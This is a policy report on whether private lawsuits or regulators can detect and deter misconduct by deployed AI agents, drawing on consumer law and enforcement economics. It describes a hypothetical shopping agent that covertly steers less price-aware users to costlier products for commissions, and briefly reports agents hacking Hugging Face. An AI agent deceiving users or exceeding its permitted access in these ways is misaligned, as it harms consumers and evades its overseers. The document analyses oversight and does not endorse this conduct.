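# Can Private Enforcement Oversee Deployed AI Agents?

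## Private enforcers, regulators and what oversight requires

In private enforcement, someone other than a public authority, such as a competitor, a consumer group or an injured customer, takes legal action against a violation of the law. In public enforcement, a regulator, an attorney general (the chief law officer of a US state or the federal government) or another public authority investigates and sanctions violations. Most countries use a mixture of the two to police how companies treat consumers. Both now have to deal with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as browsing, buying or running code, with limited human direction.

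Suppose a company offers an agent that shops for its users. Someone asks for a kettle, and the agent searches several stores and buys one with a stored card. The company earns a commission from some of the stores. The agent keeps a record of past purchases, which shows which users compare prices. It offers users who don't compare prices a $60 kettle and leaves out a near-identical one at $45. These users get a working kettle, but they can't see what the agent offers anyone else.

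The kettle is hypothetical, but the UK's consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), includes a similar service as a case study in its research report *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). The CMA lists hidden incentives and biased recommendations among the risks. It also warned that tailoring behaviour more finely to each user could make steering harder for consumers to see.

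Several companies may be involved in providing one agent. One trains the model, another builds the shopping service on top of it, and a retailer may put that service on its website. An operator is any company that develops or deploys an agent and may be legally responsible for what the agent does. The distinction between developers and deployers often matters because they hold different information. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing knowledge gaps between these companies.

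### Five steps from conduct to deterrence

Anyone who wants to hold the kettle agent's operator to the law, whether a shopper or a regulator, has to get through the same five steps:

1. Notice the conduct. A single receipt for a $60 kettle is no sign of anything. The violation lies in the difference between users.
2. Trace it to an operator. The steering might come from the model, from the shopping company's instructions to it, or from a store that wrote its product page to sway agents.
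3. Prove it. A court or regulator needs evidence that the pattern exists and that it breaks a rule. A claim for damages also needs evidence of loss.
4. Impose a remedy. This may be compensation, a fine or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.
5. Change future behaviour. The operator has to alter the agent, and other operators have to conclude that the same conduct would cost them more than they would gain.

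The detection probability is the chance that someone notices a violation and traces it to the company responsible. Deterrence means changing behaviour by making violations unprofitable, and is easily confused with a remedy. If the operator refunds $15 to the one user who complains but keeps steering the others, oversight has failed because the remedy did not change the operator's behaviour.

### Who the private enforcers are

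Competitors sue to win back sales. In the kettle case, the plaintiff could be the store with the $45 kettle or a company with a rival shopping agent. The store knows its own prices and can see how many orders arrive through the agent, so it may notice a drop in orders that no shopper would notice, but it cannot see why the agent passed it over. It would ask for an injunction and its lost profits.

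However, a competitor's interests only partly overlap with those of shoppers. Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* describes how established businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers to stifle digital tools that help consumers, and reports that Amazon and others now use these tactics against people who shop with ChatGPT and other agents. A store that might sue the kettle agent for hiding a bargain might equally sue an agent for being too good at finding bargains elsewhere.

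Consumer and advocacy groups want a practice to stop, and usually want the ruling to bind the rest of the industry. They can collect complaints from many people and compare them. They can also run an external audit, a structured test of a system by people outside the company that runs it. For instance, they can send the agent the same request from accounts with different shopping histories. They are therefore the best placed of the three to see when an agent treats users differently, provided they have the money and the operator doesn't block the test accounts. Their usual remedy is an injunction, though in the EU some of them can also obtain compensation for consumers. Some groups are already interested in the subject. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* describes agents as "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice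 of using personal data to tailor prices.

Injured individuals mostly want their money back. They have evidence no outsider has, such as the instruction they gave, the agent's replies and the final bill, but they know nothing about other users. They can seek damages or a refund, but a $15 loss doesn't justify hiring a lawyer, so in practice small losses reach a US court through a class action, one lawsuit brought on behalf of many people with similar claims. Statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation that the plaintiff can claim without proving the amount of the loss, can also make a small claim worth bringing.

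### Legal routes in the United States and the European Union

No US or EU statute creates a general right to sue over AI agents. Plaintiffs have to bring their claims under older laws, and which laws they can use depends on who they are.

| Route | Who can sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| US tort law (negligence, fraud, product liability) | Injured people and businesses | Damages |
| California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | Public authorities; private parties who have lost money or property | Injunction and restitution; civil penalties only for public authorities |
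| Lanham Act (US federal law on false advertising) | Businesses with harm to their sales or reputation | Injunction, damages, the defendant's profits |
| US statutes with an individual right to sue, such as the California Invasion of Privacy Act | People whose rights under the statute the defendant violated | Damages, in some statutes of a fixed amount; often an injunction |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Competitors and associations, as national law provides; harmed consumers | Injunction; for consumers, compensation, a price reduction or release from the contract |
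| EU Representative Actions Directive | Consumer bodies that a member state has approved | Injunction and redress for groups of consumers |

Tort law is the broadest of the US routes and probably the least useful to the kettle buyer. In most states, negligence plaintiffs cannot recover purely financial losses, so the buyer would usually have to allege some form of misrepresentation. Fraud requires proof that the company knew it was misleading people or didn't care whether it was, which is hard to show if the agent learned the steering in training and nobody at the company chose it. The same difficulty arises under US hacking law. In *A view from DC*, an October 2026 opinion column, Zweifel-Keegan recounts Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators but considered the hacking statutes poorly suited to extending liability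 to them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer.

Consumer protection law mostly avoids the problem, because liability depends on what the practice does to the consumer. But only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the main federal provision, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Private plaintiffs have to use state law, and the UCL is among the broadest state statutes. It covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a plaintiff can often use it to enforce another statute that carries no private right to sue. Its remedies are weak, however. A private plaintiff can recover what the defendant took and get an injunction, but cannot get damages.

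In the EU, the kettle case falls most naturally under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading and aggressive practices. Chronopoulos's *Enforcing Unfair Competition Law Against AI-Driven Dark Patterns* calls the directive the primary instrument for judging manipulative online design. Its list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances includes displaying search results without clearly disclosing that a seller paid for a higher ranking. If the commissions bought the $60 kettle its place, and a court accepts that an agent's answer to a shopping request is a search result, a plaintiff would not need to argue about how the average consumer would react.

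The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives individuals no right to sue for damages, though a person who suspects a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority. Article 110 added the Act to the list of laws that consumer bodies can enforce under the Representative Actions Directive. An approved body can therefore go to court over a breach that harms, or may harm, the collective interests of consumers. To get an injunction, it doesn't have to prove that any particular consumer lost money or that the company was at fault.

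This connection is of little use for a shopping agent at present. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, but most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems. These are products (or safety components of products) covered by certain EU safety laws, and systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Ordinary retail is not one of those areas. Legislators have also postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. The main rules that remain are the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system and a ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and a $15 overcharge is unlikely to count as significant harm. A consumer body would do better to bring its collective action under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which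 such actions can also enforce.

### What regulators have said about agents, and what they can do

UK and US regulators took much the same position on responsibility in 2026. In its March guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA wrote that "you are responsible for what an AI agent does". Businesses are responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. One of the CMA's examples, a comparison service whose agent looks for the cheapest matching deals, is close to the kettle case. The CMA expects such a service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. The guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's note *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer statutes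 it interprets are. In its research report, the CMA went further and wrote that steering which harms consumers' economic interests is "likely to be unlawful".

In the United States, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, made a similar point at a Reuters event on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool and objected to language that treats agents as people, saying that companies use it to shield themselves from liability. These statements help most with the tracing step, since a shopping company that deploys someone else's model cannot answer a consumer-law complaint by pointing to the model's developer, but they do not make anyone more likely to notice the steering.

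The regulators' formal powers differ a good deal. The CMA has had direct enforcement powers in consumer law since April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and make it compensate consumers. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), another law firm's summary, confirms that these powers cover the conduct of agents as they do human conduct. Chronopoulos considers the CMA particularly well placed to deter manipulative design, because it can reach binding decisions quickly, order a company to stop in the interim and draw on its own data and technology unit. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* reports that the CMA is also building systems to detect harm to consumers. Large fines do not help the CMA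 notice harm, but these systems would if they work on personalised agents.

The FTC has had authority over unfair and deceptive practices since 1938. It can sue, and it can compel companies to hand over information and executives to testify. Its power to take money from a company is much narrower than the CMA's. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in AMG Capital Management v. FTC, it also cannot get refunds for consumers through Section 13(b) of its statute, which had been its quickest route. FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a hearing that this gap limits the agency's ability to compensate people, PYMNTS reported. The FTC can still pursue refunds by a slower route, and it can seek penalties from companies that break an existing order or certain rules.

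It is uncertain how far the FTC will use these powers in a case like the kettle. In July 2026 it released its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for public comment. Under the proposal, a company that steers its system away from the objectives users set or reasonably expect is likely to deceive them, unless it gives adequate notice. Profit is one of the motives covered, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains, and the kettle agent seems to fit. But the FTC presented the proposal to the public as a response to ideological distortion and did not mention shopping. And because the violation is the failure to disclose, an operator could presumably keep its commissions if it disclosed them prominently enough.

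The agency's willingness to act has also changed with its leadership and with events. At the end of 2025 it withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, on the grounds that the order unduly burdened innovation. In April 2026 Ferguson told lawmakers that the FTC should not be an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). By the end of September the FTC was preparing formal demands to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and to METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes the investigation as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. However, a break-in at a well-known company is very easy to notice, so the FTC's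 response to it is little evidence of whether the agency would find a few million small overcharges.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which most agents run. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the model's developer. National authorities are usually responsible for the shopping service built on the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents blur the division between those authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which could delay intervention. In any case, steering shoppers to more expensive kettles is mainly a breach of consumer law, which national bodies and private plaintiffs enforce. The Commission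 is therefore a poor comparator for the kettle case, but a useful one for dangerous behaviour that originates in a model.

EU and UK rules on unfair practices are similar in substance, and US law also reaches manipulative design, so the choice of enforcer is largely separate from the choice of rule. Germany relies mostly on lawsuits by trader and consumer associations, the UK relies on an authority that can impose fines, and the US FTC mostly has to go to court. Chronopoulos asks which of these approaches would work best against AI-driven practices, and notes that no comparative analysis is available.

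## What economic theory predicts about private and public enforcement

Economists have compared private and public enforcement since the 1970s, mostly for price-fixing, pollution and accidents. Their models contain nothing about software, but they depend on quantities we can try to estimate for an AI agent: what the operator gains, what users lose, how likely anyone is to notice, and what a lawsuit costs.

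### When a violation stops paying

Take an operator that cares only about money. A violation earns it a gain b. With detection probability p, the operator has to pay a sanction S. (For now, assume that detection always leads to the sanction.) The violation does not pay if

p × S ≥ b

In a larger version of the kettle case, a shopping agent steers a million users towards slightly more expensive products. Each user loses $4, for a total of $4 million. The operator earns $3 million of this in commissions and the stores keep the rest. A lawsuit would cost a user $500, so nobody sues alone. If p is 0.05, the sanction must be at least $3 million ÷ 0.05 = $60 million to make the steering unprofitable. That is $60 per user, or 15 times each user's loss.

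The usual remedies fall a long way short of this figure or far exceed it.

| What the operator pays if someone catches it | Total | Lowest p that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution of its gain | $3 million | 100% |
| Compensation for users' losses | $4 million | 75% |
| $60 per user | $60 million | 5% |
| Statutory damages of $1,000 per user | $1 billion | 0.3% |

If an operator only has to return its gain when caught, it still profits on average unless it is caught every time. This is a serious weakness in a law like the UCL, which limits private plaintiffs to restitution and an injunction. An injunction stops future steering but does not recover past commissions. Statutory damages of $1,000 per user, by contrast, are too high. At p = 0.05, the expected sanction is $50 million for a practice that did $4 million of harm.

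For a fixed detection probability p, the standard rule is that the sanction should equal the harm divided by p, which is $80 million here. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give this rule, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, in *law, public enforcement of*. The expected sanction then equals the harm, so a company goes ahead only if its gain is larger than the harm it causes. A sanction of $60 million is enough to deter this operator, while $80 million would also deter one that kept the whole $4 million.

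If the line between steering and honest recommendation were perfectly clear, an expected sanction of $50 million would keep operators on the right side of it, and nobody would pay anything. When courts can make mistakes, the threat of a large award can also drive out honest operators. Suppose an honest operator, also earning $3 million, thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a court will mistake its rankings for steering and award $1 billion. Its expected loss is $5 million, so it does better to close the service. This is one form of over-enforcement, enforcement whose costs, including the lawful conduct it discourages, exceed the harm it prevents.

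Mistakes also weaken deterrence of actual violators. Polinsky and Shavell write εA for the chance that a court clears a violator and εC for the chance that it condemns a company that complied. The condition becomes

(1 − εA − εC) × p × S ≥ b

Wrongful acquittals lower the expected sanction for a violation, and wrongful findings of violation make compliance less worthwhile. If the wrongful acquittal rate (εA) is 20% and the wrongful finding rate (εC) is 10%, the sanction needed in the steering case rises from $60 million to about $86 million. Error rates this high seem quite possible when the question is why an agent recommended one kettle over another.

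### Paying private enforcers

The value of p, treated as fixed so far, depends on how hard people look for violations, and that effort depends on what they earn by looking. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private individuals and firms investigate violations, prosecute them and keep the fine. An enforcer who lost would pay the defendant's legal costs.

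Their main concern was corruption. An official on a salary gains little from a conviction, while the offender may lose a great deal, so both can profit from a bribe. An enforcer who keeps the whole fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. The proposal also gives people a motive to look for violations. A law firm that could keep $60 million for exposing the steering would be willing to pay for thousands of test accounts.

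The idea has precedents. Landes and Posner (1974) recount in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that England for centuries paid bounties for catching criminals and split fines between the Crown and the enforcer, and gradually abandoned this system in the nineteenth century. They also consider the modern antitrust class action a close relative of the proposal, because the lawyer in effect takes over the claims of people who never chose to sue.

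### Why a high fine can produce too much enforcement

Landes and Posner nevertheless disagreed with Becker and Stigler. They began with how an ideal public agency would save money. Investigators are expensive, but a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. An agency that wants an expected sanction of $4 million could catch every violator and fine each $4 million, or catch one in twenty and fine each $80 million. Both deter equally, but the second option requires far fewer investigators. The agency should therefore set the fine as high as violators can pay and keep p low.

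The agency set the fine at $80 million so that it could employ few investigators. If private enforcers did the same job and kept the fines, they would earn $80 million for each violation they proved, so any investigation that cost less would be worth undertaking. New firms would enter until the average cost of proving a violation equaled the fine. Enforcers as a group would then spend everything they collected, and p would be well above one in twenty.

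In the model, a higher fine raises p, even though it can deter enough violations to shrink the enforcement industry. Each remaining violation is worth more to whoever proves it, so enforcers spend more on each one. The legislature can respond by reducing the fine, but it then gives up some inexpensive deterrence. Even at the best fine available under private enforcement, Landes and Posner find that p is higher than an ideal agency would choose.

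Statutory damages of $1,000 per user would have this effect on the steering case. A possible award of $1 billion would attract many law firms and raise p above 0.05. If p rose to 0.2, the expected sanction would be $200 million, fifty times the harm.

Landes and Posner's argument also covers laws that forbid more than the legislature intended. A public agency can ignore harmless violations, as building inspectors and traffic police often do, but a profit-seeking enforcer will pursue any violation that pays. Making losing plaintiffs cover the defendant's costs doesn't help when the conduct clearly violates the law as written. This matters for AI agents because plaintiffs have to rely on older statutes. Landes and Posner acknowledge, however, that discretion also lets officials punish political opponents or pursue every firm in a market except one. Private enforcement would remove that abuse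 of discretion.

The over-enforcement result comes from comparing private enforcers with an ideal public agency. Landes and Posner acknowledge that a comparison with actual agencies would need a theory of how public bodies behave. The FTC generally cannot fine first-time violators of Section 5, so it cannot combine a high fine with a low p against them. The CMA can, but its fines are capped at 10% of worldwide turnover, so it could fine an operator $60 million only if that turnover were at least $600 million. In US consumer law, the case for leaving enforcement to the FTC is therefore much weaker than it is in the model.

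### When private enforcers do too little

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that private enforcement can also produce too little deterrence. Private enforcers have to cover their costs out of fines. If they deter nearly everyone, they still have to pay for monitoring but have hardly any violators left to fine. A public agency can run at a loss, and should do so when violations are very harmful.

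His worked example shows how the problem arises. In round figures, suppose nobody can pay a fine above $100, and people's gains from a violation are spread evenly between $0 and $100. Catching a fraction p of violators costs $25 × p per member of the population. With the fine at $100, the expected fine is $100 × p, which deters everyone who would gain less than that. The remaining fraction of the population, 1 − p, commits the violation, so fine revenue per member of the population is $100 × p × (1 − p).

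Competing enforcers enter until revenue equals cost:

100 × p × (1 − p) = 25 × p, so p = 0.75

A monopolist chooses the p that maximizes revenue minus cost, which is 0.375. It goes no higher because catching more people today leaves fewer violators to fine. Neither figure depends on the harm, once the harm is large enough to be worth controlling by that method, but the ideal agency's p does.

| Harm per violation | Ideal agency | Competing enforcers | Monopolist |
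|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 45% | 75% | 37.5% |
| $100 | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| $125 or more | 100% | 75% | 37.5% |

At $70 competing enforcers enforce too much, as Landes and Posner predicted. At $125 they enforce too little, and the monopolist enforces too little in every row. In these figures, enforcement costs the same whoever does it. Polinsky has a more general result that does not require equal costs. He shows that if fines can in principle deter everyone and the harm is large enough, private enforcers do too little and public enforcement is better, even when it is much more expensive.

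Enforcement costs matter more when harms are smaller. Competing enforcers may duplicate each other's investigations, while a public agency has no profit motive to keep its spending down. Polinsky gives an example in which competing firms cost 1.5 times as much as a monopolist and the agency costs twice as much. In that example, the monopolist is best when harm is low, competing firms when it is intermediate and the agency when it is high.

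One possible remedy is to pay enforcers a bounty larger than the fine. This works when enforcers compete, because a high enough bounty covers the cost of achieving almost any probability p of catching a violator. It fails with a monopolist, who in the worked example never catches more than half of violators, however large the bounty. A more elaborate payment schedule also fails if it still depends on the number of people caught. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later paper on monopolistic enforcers, strengthens this result by working out exactly which levels of monitoring such payments can sustain.

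This implies that enforcers funded by recoveries are badly suited to monitoring AI agents continuously. A law firm that tests shopping agents every month earns nothing in the months when it finds no steering, even if its tests deterred it. A consumer group with donors or a public grant can keep testing for longer because it doesn't have to break even on each investigation.

### Who holds the information

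These models assume that enforcers must pay to detect violations. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, starts with what people already know. If victims know who harmed them, society should let them sue, because the prospect of damages leads them to reveal information that an agency would have to pay to discover. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, and the victim of a car accident usually knows who the other driver was. Landes and Posner agree about these cases, because when p is already close to 1, a high fine cannot induce wasteful searching, and damages roughly equal to the harm are enough.

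Shavell thinks public enforcement is often better when finding the violator takes effort, because bounties invite false accusations and each private searcher ignores how its finds reduce what is left for others. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) adds that private parties may be unable to recover the cost of a large shared information system, such as a fingerprint database. The nearest equivalent for shopping agents would be a permanent bank of test accounts with different purchase histories. Whoever built it would have trouble keeping the rewards, since another law firm could read the published results and file suit first.

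The steering case doesn't quite match either of Shavell's situations. A burglary victim knows about the loss but not who caused it, whereas a user of the shopping agent knows which company provides it but doesn't realize there has been a loss. Shavell's discussion of safety regulation is closer. People cannot judge some dangers because they lack the expertise, and cannot observe others, such as those in a restaurant's kitchen, because they don't have access. Similarly, a shopper cannot see other users' sessions.

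This favours a regulator, but less strongly than it first appears. Shavell says that the important features are size, coordinated staff and an interest in deterrence as well as penalties, and that an organisation can have these without being a government agency. A well-funded consumer group could have most of them, though it would have to file a lawsuit before it could compel an operator to open its records.

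Competitors are a special case because they often know more than either regulators or consumers. *Private v. public antitrust enforcement* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2008) models a company whose conduct either breaks competition law or makes the company more efficient. Its rival knows which, while the government has only an imperfect signal. The rival loses sales either way, so it may sue over conduct that is good for consumers. If courts are accurate enough, such suits are unprofitable, and adding private enforcement to public enforcement always helps. If courts are less accurate, it helps only when the government is sufficiently inefficient at litigation. Relying on private enforcement alone is never strictly the best arrangement.

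The store with the $45 kettle has the same mixed motives as this rival but knows less, because it cannot see the agent's reasons.

### The private and social gain from a lawsuit

Even a plaintiff with all the relevant information may make the wrong decision about whether to sue, from society's point of view. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003) describes a plaintiff that compares only its own costs with its own award. The plaintiff ignores what the defendant and the courts spend, which can lead to too many lawsuits, and how a lawsuit affects other companies' behavior, which can lead to too few.

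Shavell illustrates both possibilities with accidents. In each case suing costs the victim $3,000 and defending costs the injurer $2,000. Suppose first that there is a 10% chance of an accident that costs the victim $10,000, and no one can reduce that chance. Victims will sue, because they spend $3,000 to get $10,000. The lawsuits prevent no accidents and add $500 in expected legal costs.

Now suppose the loss is only $1,000, but a $10 precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 1%. No victim sues, so no injurer takes the precaution, and the expected loss is $100. If victims did sue, injurers would take the precaution, and the total expected cost, including legal fees, would fall to $70.

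Steering resembles the $1,000 accident. A user has no financial reason to spend $500 on a lawsuit to recover $4, even though a successful lawsuit that ended the practice could save other users nearly $4 million if the operator would otherwise repeat it. If statutory damages were $1,000, anyone with a better than even chance of winning would sue, but a million separate lawsuits would cost the users $500 million.

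A class action avoids most of this duplication but brings in a lawyer whose interests differ from those of the class. Suppose a court awards the users their $4 million and gives the lawyer a quarter of it. No firm will take the case if proving the steering costs more than $1 million. Landes and Posner also note that the operator and the lawyer can both gain from a settlement with a larger fee and smaller damages, and that no user has enough at stake to object.

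McAfee and colleagues propose separating what the defendant pays from what the plaintiff receives. The operator might pay $60 per user, for example, while the plaintiffs received $10 and the state kept the rest. In their model of competitors, the right combination of the two amounts deters violations without rewarding lawsuits against efficient conduct. In practice, the scheme could make the settlement problem worse. Landes and Posner warn that any gap between what the offender pays and what the enforcer receives gives the two a reason to make a private deal. Courts would have to review settlements closely for the scheme to work.

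### Companies that cannot pay

All these calculations assume that the operator can pay the sanction. If the steering operator has only $40 million, its expected loss at p = 0.05 is at most $2 million, which is less than its gain, so no increase in damages will deter it. Deterring it requires raising p to at least 0.075 or using a remedy other than money.

The problem is much worse for rare disasters. Suppose a developer with $20 million in assets has an agent with a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a $5 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm is $20 million, so the safeguard is worthwhile. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is 2% of $20 million, or $400,000. It will not buy the safeguard, even if victims are certain to sue and win.

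Shavell's solution is to act before the harm occurs. A fine of slightly more than $5 million would be enough to deter the developer from operating without the safeguard if the fine were certain, and the developer could afford it. An injunction could also work, and private parties can sometimes get one, but they first need to recognise the danger, as people recognise a noxious smell or a neighbour's vicious dog. Few outsiders could tell whether an agent lacks a safeguard.

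Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* identifies four considerations in choosing between lawsuits after harm and rules before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. If an agent causes a disaster, its developer may be unable to pay for the harm, which favours rules. But the developer knows its own system better than a regulator does, and this favours liability. It seems reasonable to give more weight to inability to pay when the possible damage is many times the developer's assets, provided the regulator can identify at least a few safeguards that are clearly worth having.

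### Predictions for three kinds of harm

**Harms that victims notice.** Suppose an agent books the wrong $8,000 holiday or deletes a small firm's files. The victim knows what happened and which company supplied the agent, so private enforcement should work well and a regulator would add little. The loss must still be large enough to justify a lawsuit. Shavell roughly estimates that starting one costs $5,000, based on twenty hours of a lawyer's time at 2001 rates. Compensation also deters fully only if nearly every victim claims, because an operator pays for only half the harm if half the victims claim.

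**Harms spread thinly over many users.** Once a journalist or consumer group has discovered the $4 steering, enforcement depends on class actions, associations or a public authority. Theory doesn't show that any one of these is best in general. Compensation is too small to deter the steering unless p is at least 75%, and large statutory damages attract too many lawsuits and threaten honest operators. A public authority that can impose a fine of around h/p, where h is the harm, should do better than either. An authority limited to refunds may do worse than a class action with moderate statutory damages, say $60 to $80 per user at p = 0.05.

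If nobody notices a harm, p is zero, so p × S is zero for any sanction, and neither $60 million nor $1 billion deters anyone. A large award can help only by making it worthwhile to search. That depends on whether outsiders can find the steering for less than the award would bring them, which researchers can test by experiment. If they can't, private enforcement fails at the first step, because US plaintiffs generally can't use discovery to make a company hand over internal records until they have filed a lawsuit with some factual basis. A regulator that can demand records without first proving a violation could still raise p if it chose to use that power.

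## How private and public enforcement have compared in other fields

Theory doesn't settle who finds hidden violations. Corporate fraud is a useful comparison because, as with the steering agent, the people it harms usually can't see it and the company holds the evidence. Researchers have also compared private and public enforcement of securities law, antitrust law and the laws against defrauding the government. Germany and the UK have similar consumer rules but different enforcers. None of these studies covers AI, so what they imply for agents depends on how similar the enforcers' information and incentives would be.

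### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, worked out who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from a register of 2,171 securities class actions, in which shareholders sue a company for misleading them, and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that courts had dismissed and those that settled for under $3 million, because small settlements often indicate weak claims. For each remaining case, they read roughly 800 news articles to find the person or organisation that set off the scandal. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

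The company's own board or managers exposed the fraud in roughly a third of the cases. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator | 7% |
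| Shareholders | 3% |
| Plaintiffs' law firms | 3% |

Law firms exposed only 3% of these frauds, even though every fraud in the sample led to a class action. The firms mostly wait for a share price to fall sharply and then sue. In these cases the price fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the exposure. There is no such public signal when a shopping agent steers its users, so a law firm that relied on one would never start a case. The two kinds of regulator together exposed 20% of the frauds. Industry regulators sometimes came across a fraud while using their power to demand information for another purpose.

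Money made a considerable difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive part of what it recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and only 14% of the frauds in other industries. Other differences between healthcare and the rest may explain some of this gap, though it remained after Dyck and his co-authors controlled for several of them. In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) also concluded that the rewards had not increased frivolous suits.

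Without a reward, exposing a fraud usually left people worse off. Of the employees who came forward under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with very different duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client, compared with about 15% of auditors who did not expose one.

Legal duties also seem to have had an effect. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, a new auditing standard gave accountants more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of detections rose from 6% to 24%. The SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. Dyck and colleagues found no effect from the protection against retaliation that Congress gave employees in 2002.

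These results suggest that insiders are more likely than plaintiffs' lawyers to expose misconduct by an AI agent. An engineer who told the agent to favour high-commission stores would know about the steering without searching for it. But the agent may instead have learned to favour those stores in training. Employees would then find out only by testing it, and an operator that profits from the steering has little reason to run the test. In that case, a reward for informants would achieve less than a duty to test, similar to the duty that auditors acquired.

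The size of the case matters too. Access to inside information raised the chance that someone would expose a fraud by about 15 percentage points, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. They infer that outsiders will pay for a difficult investigation if enough is at stake. The median fraud in their sample cost the company and others responsible $34 million in fines and settlements. If an agent's steering cost users $4 million in total, few outsiders would investigate it unless the law allowed awards well above the loss.

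The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it shows what share of detections each group made, but not the detection probability p, which also depends on the frauds that nobody found.

### Stock markets and securities regulators

In the best-known cross-country study, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006) compared securities laws and stock markets in 49 countries. They scored each country's disclosure rules, the rules under which investors can win damages, and the formal powers of its regulator. Countries with stronger disclosure and liability rules had larger stock markets, while the regulator's powers made little difference. The World Bank adopted this conclusion and advised governments that private monitoring and enforcement did more than public enforcement to develop securities markets.

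Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, thought the earlier study had measured regulators badly. Its index gave a regulator points for independence, for powers to investigate and issue orders, and for the criminal penalties available, but a regulator can have all of these and lack the staff to use them. They instead measured securities regulation staff per million people and the regulator's budget relative to the size of the economy.

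The same country can rank very differently on formal powers and on resources. France scored well above average on formal powers, but its regulator's budget was about a third of the average. The Netherlands was slightly below average on powers but well above average on resources. Staffing also varied among similar economies. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulators per million people, while Spain had slightly more than eight.

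The result for public enforcement reversed with the new measures. Jackson and Roe's main sample had staffing figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34. They ran twenty regressions of market size on staffing, with different measures of market size and different controls, and the relationship was statistically significant in nineteen. For budgets it was significant every time. They estimated that a country whose regulator had a budget one standard deviation higher had a stock market nearly twice as large relative to its economy. The equivalent increase for stronger disclosure rules was less than 20%. Liability rules, which come closest to measuring lawsuits, rarely had a significant positive relationship with market size, and the relationship was sometimes negative.

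This does not show that regulators cause markets to grow. Demand for better-funded regulators may be higher in countries with many shareholders, and Jackson and Roe expect causation to run in both directions. Small financial centres such as Hong Kong also strongly influence the results. When Jackson and Roe used a method that gives unusual countries less weight, the regulator's resources were significant in half of the regressions and disclosure rules in 63%. Disclosure rules are also hard to classify. The 2006 study counted them as private enforcement because they help investors protect themselves, but public authorities often enforce them.

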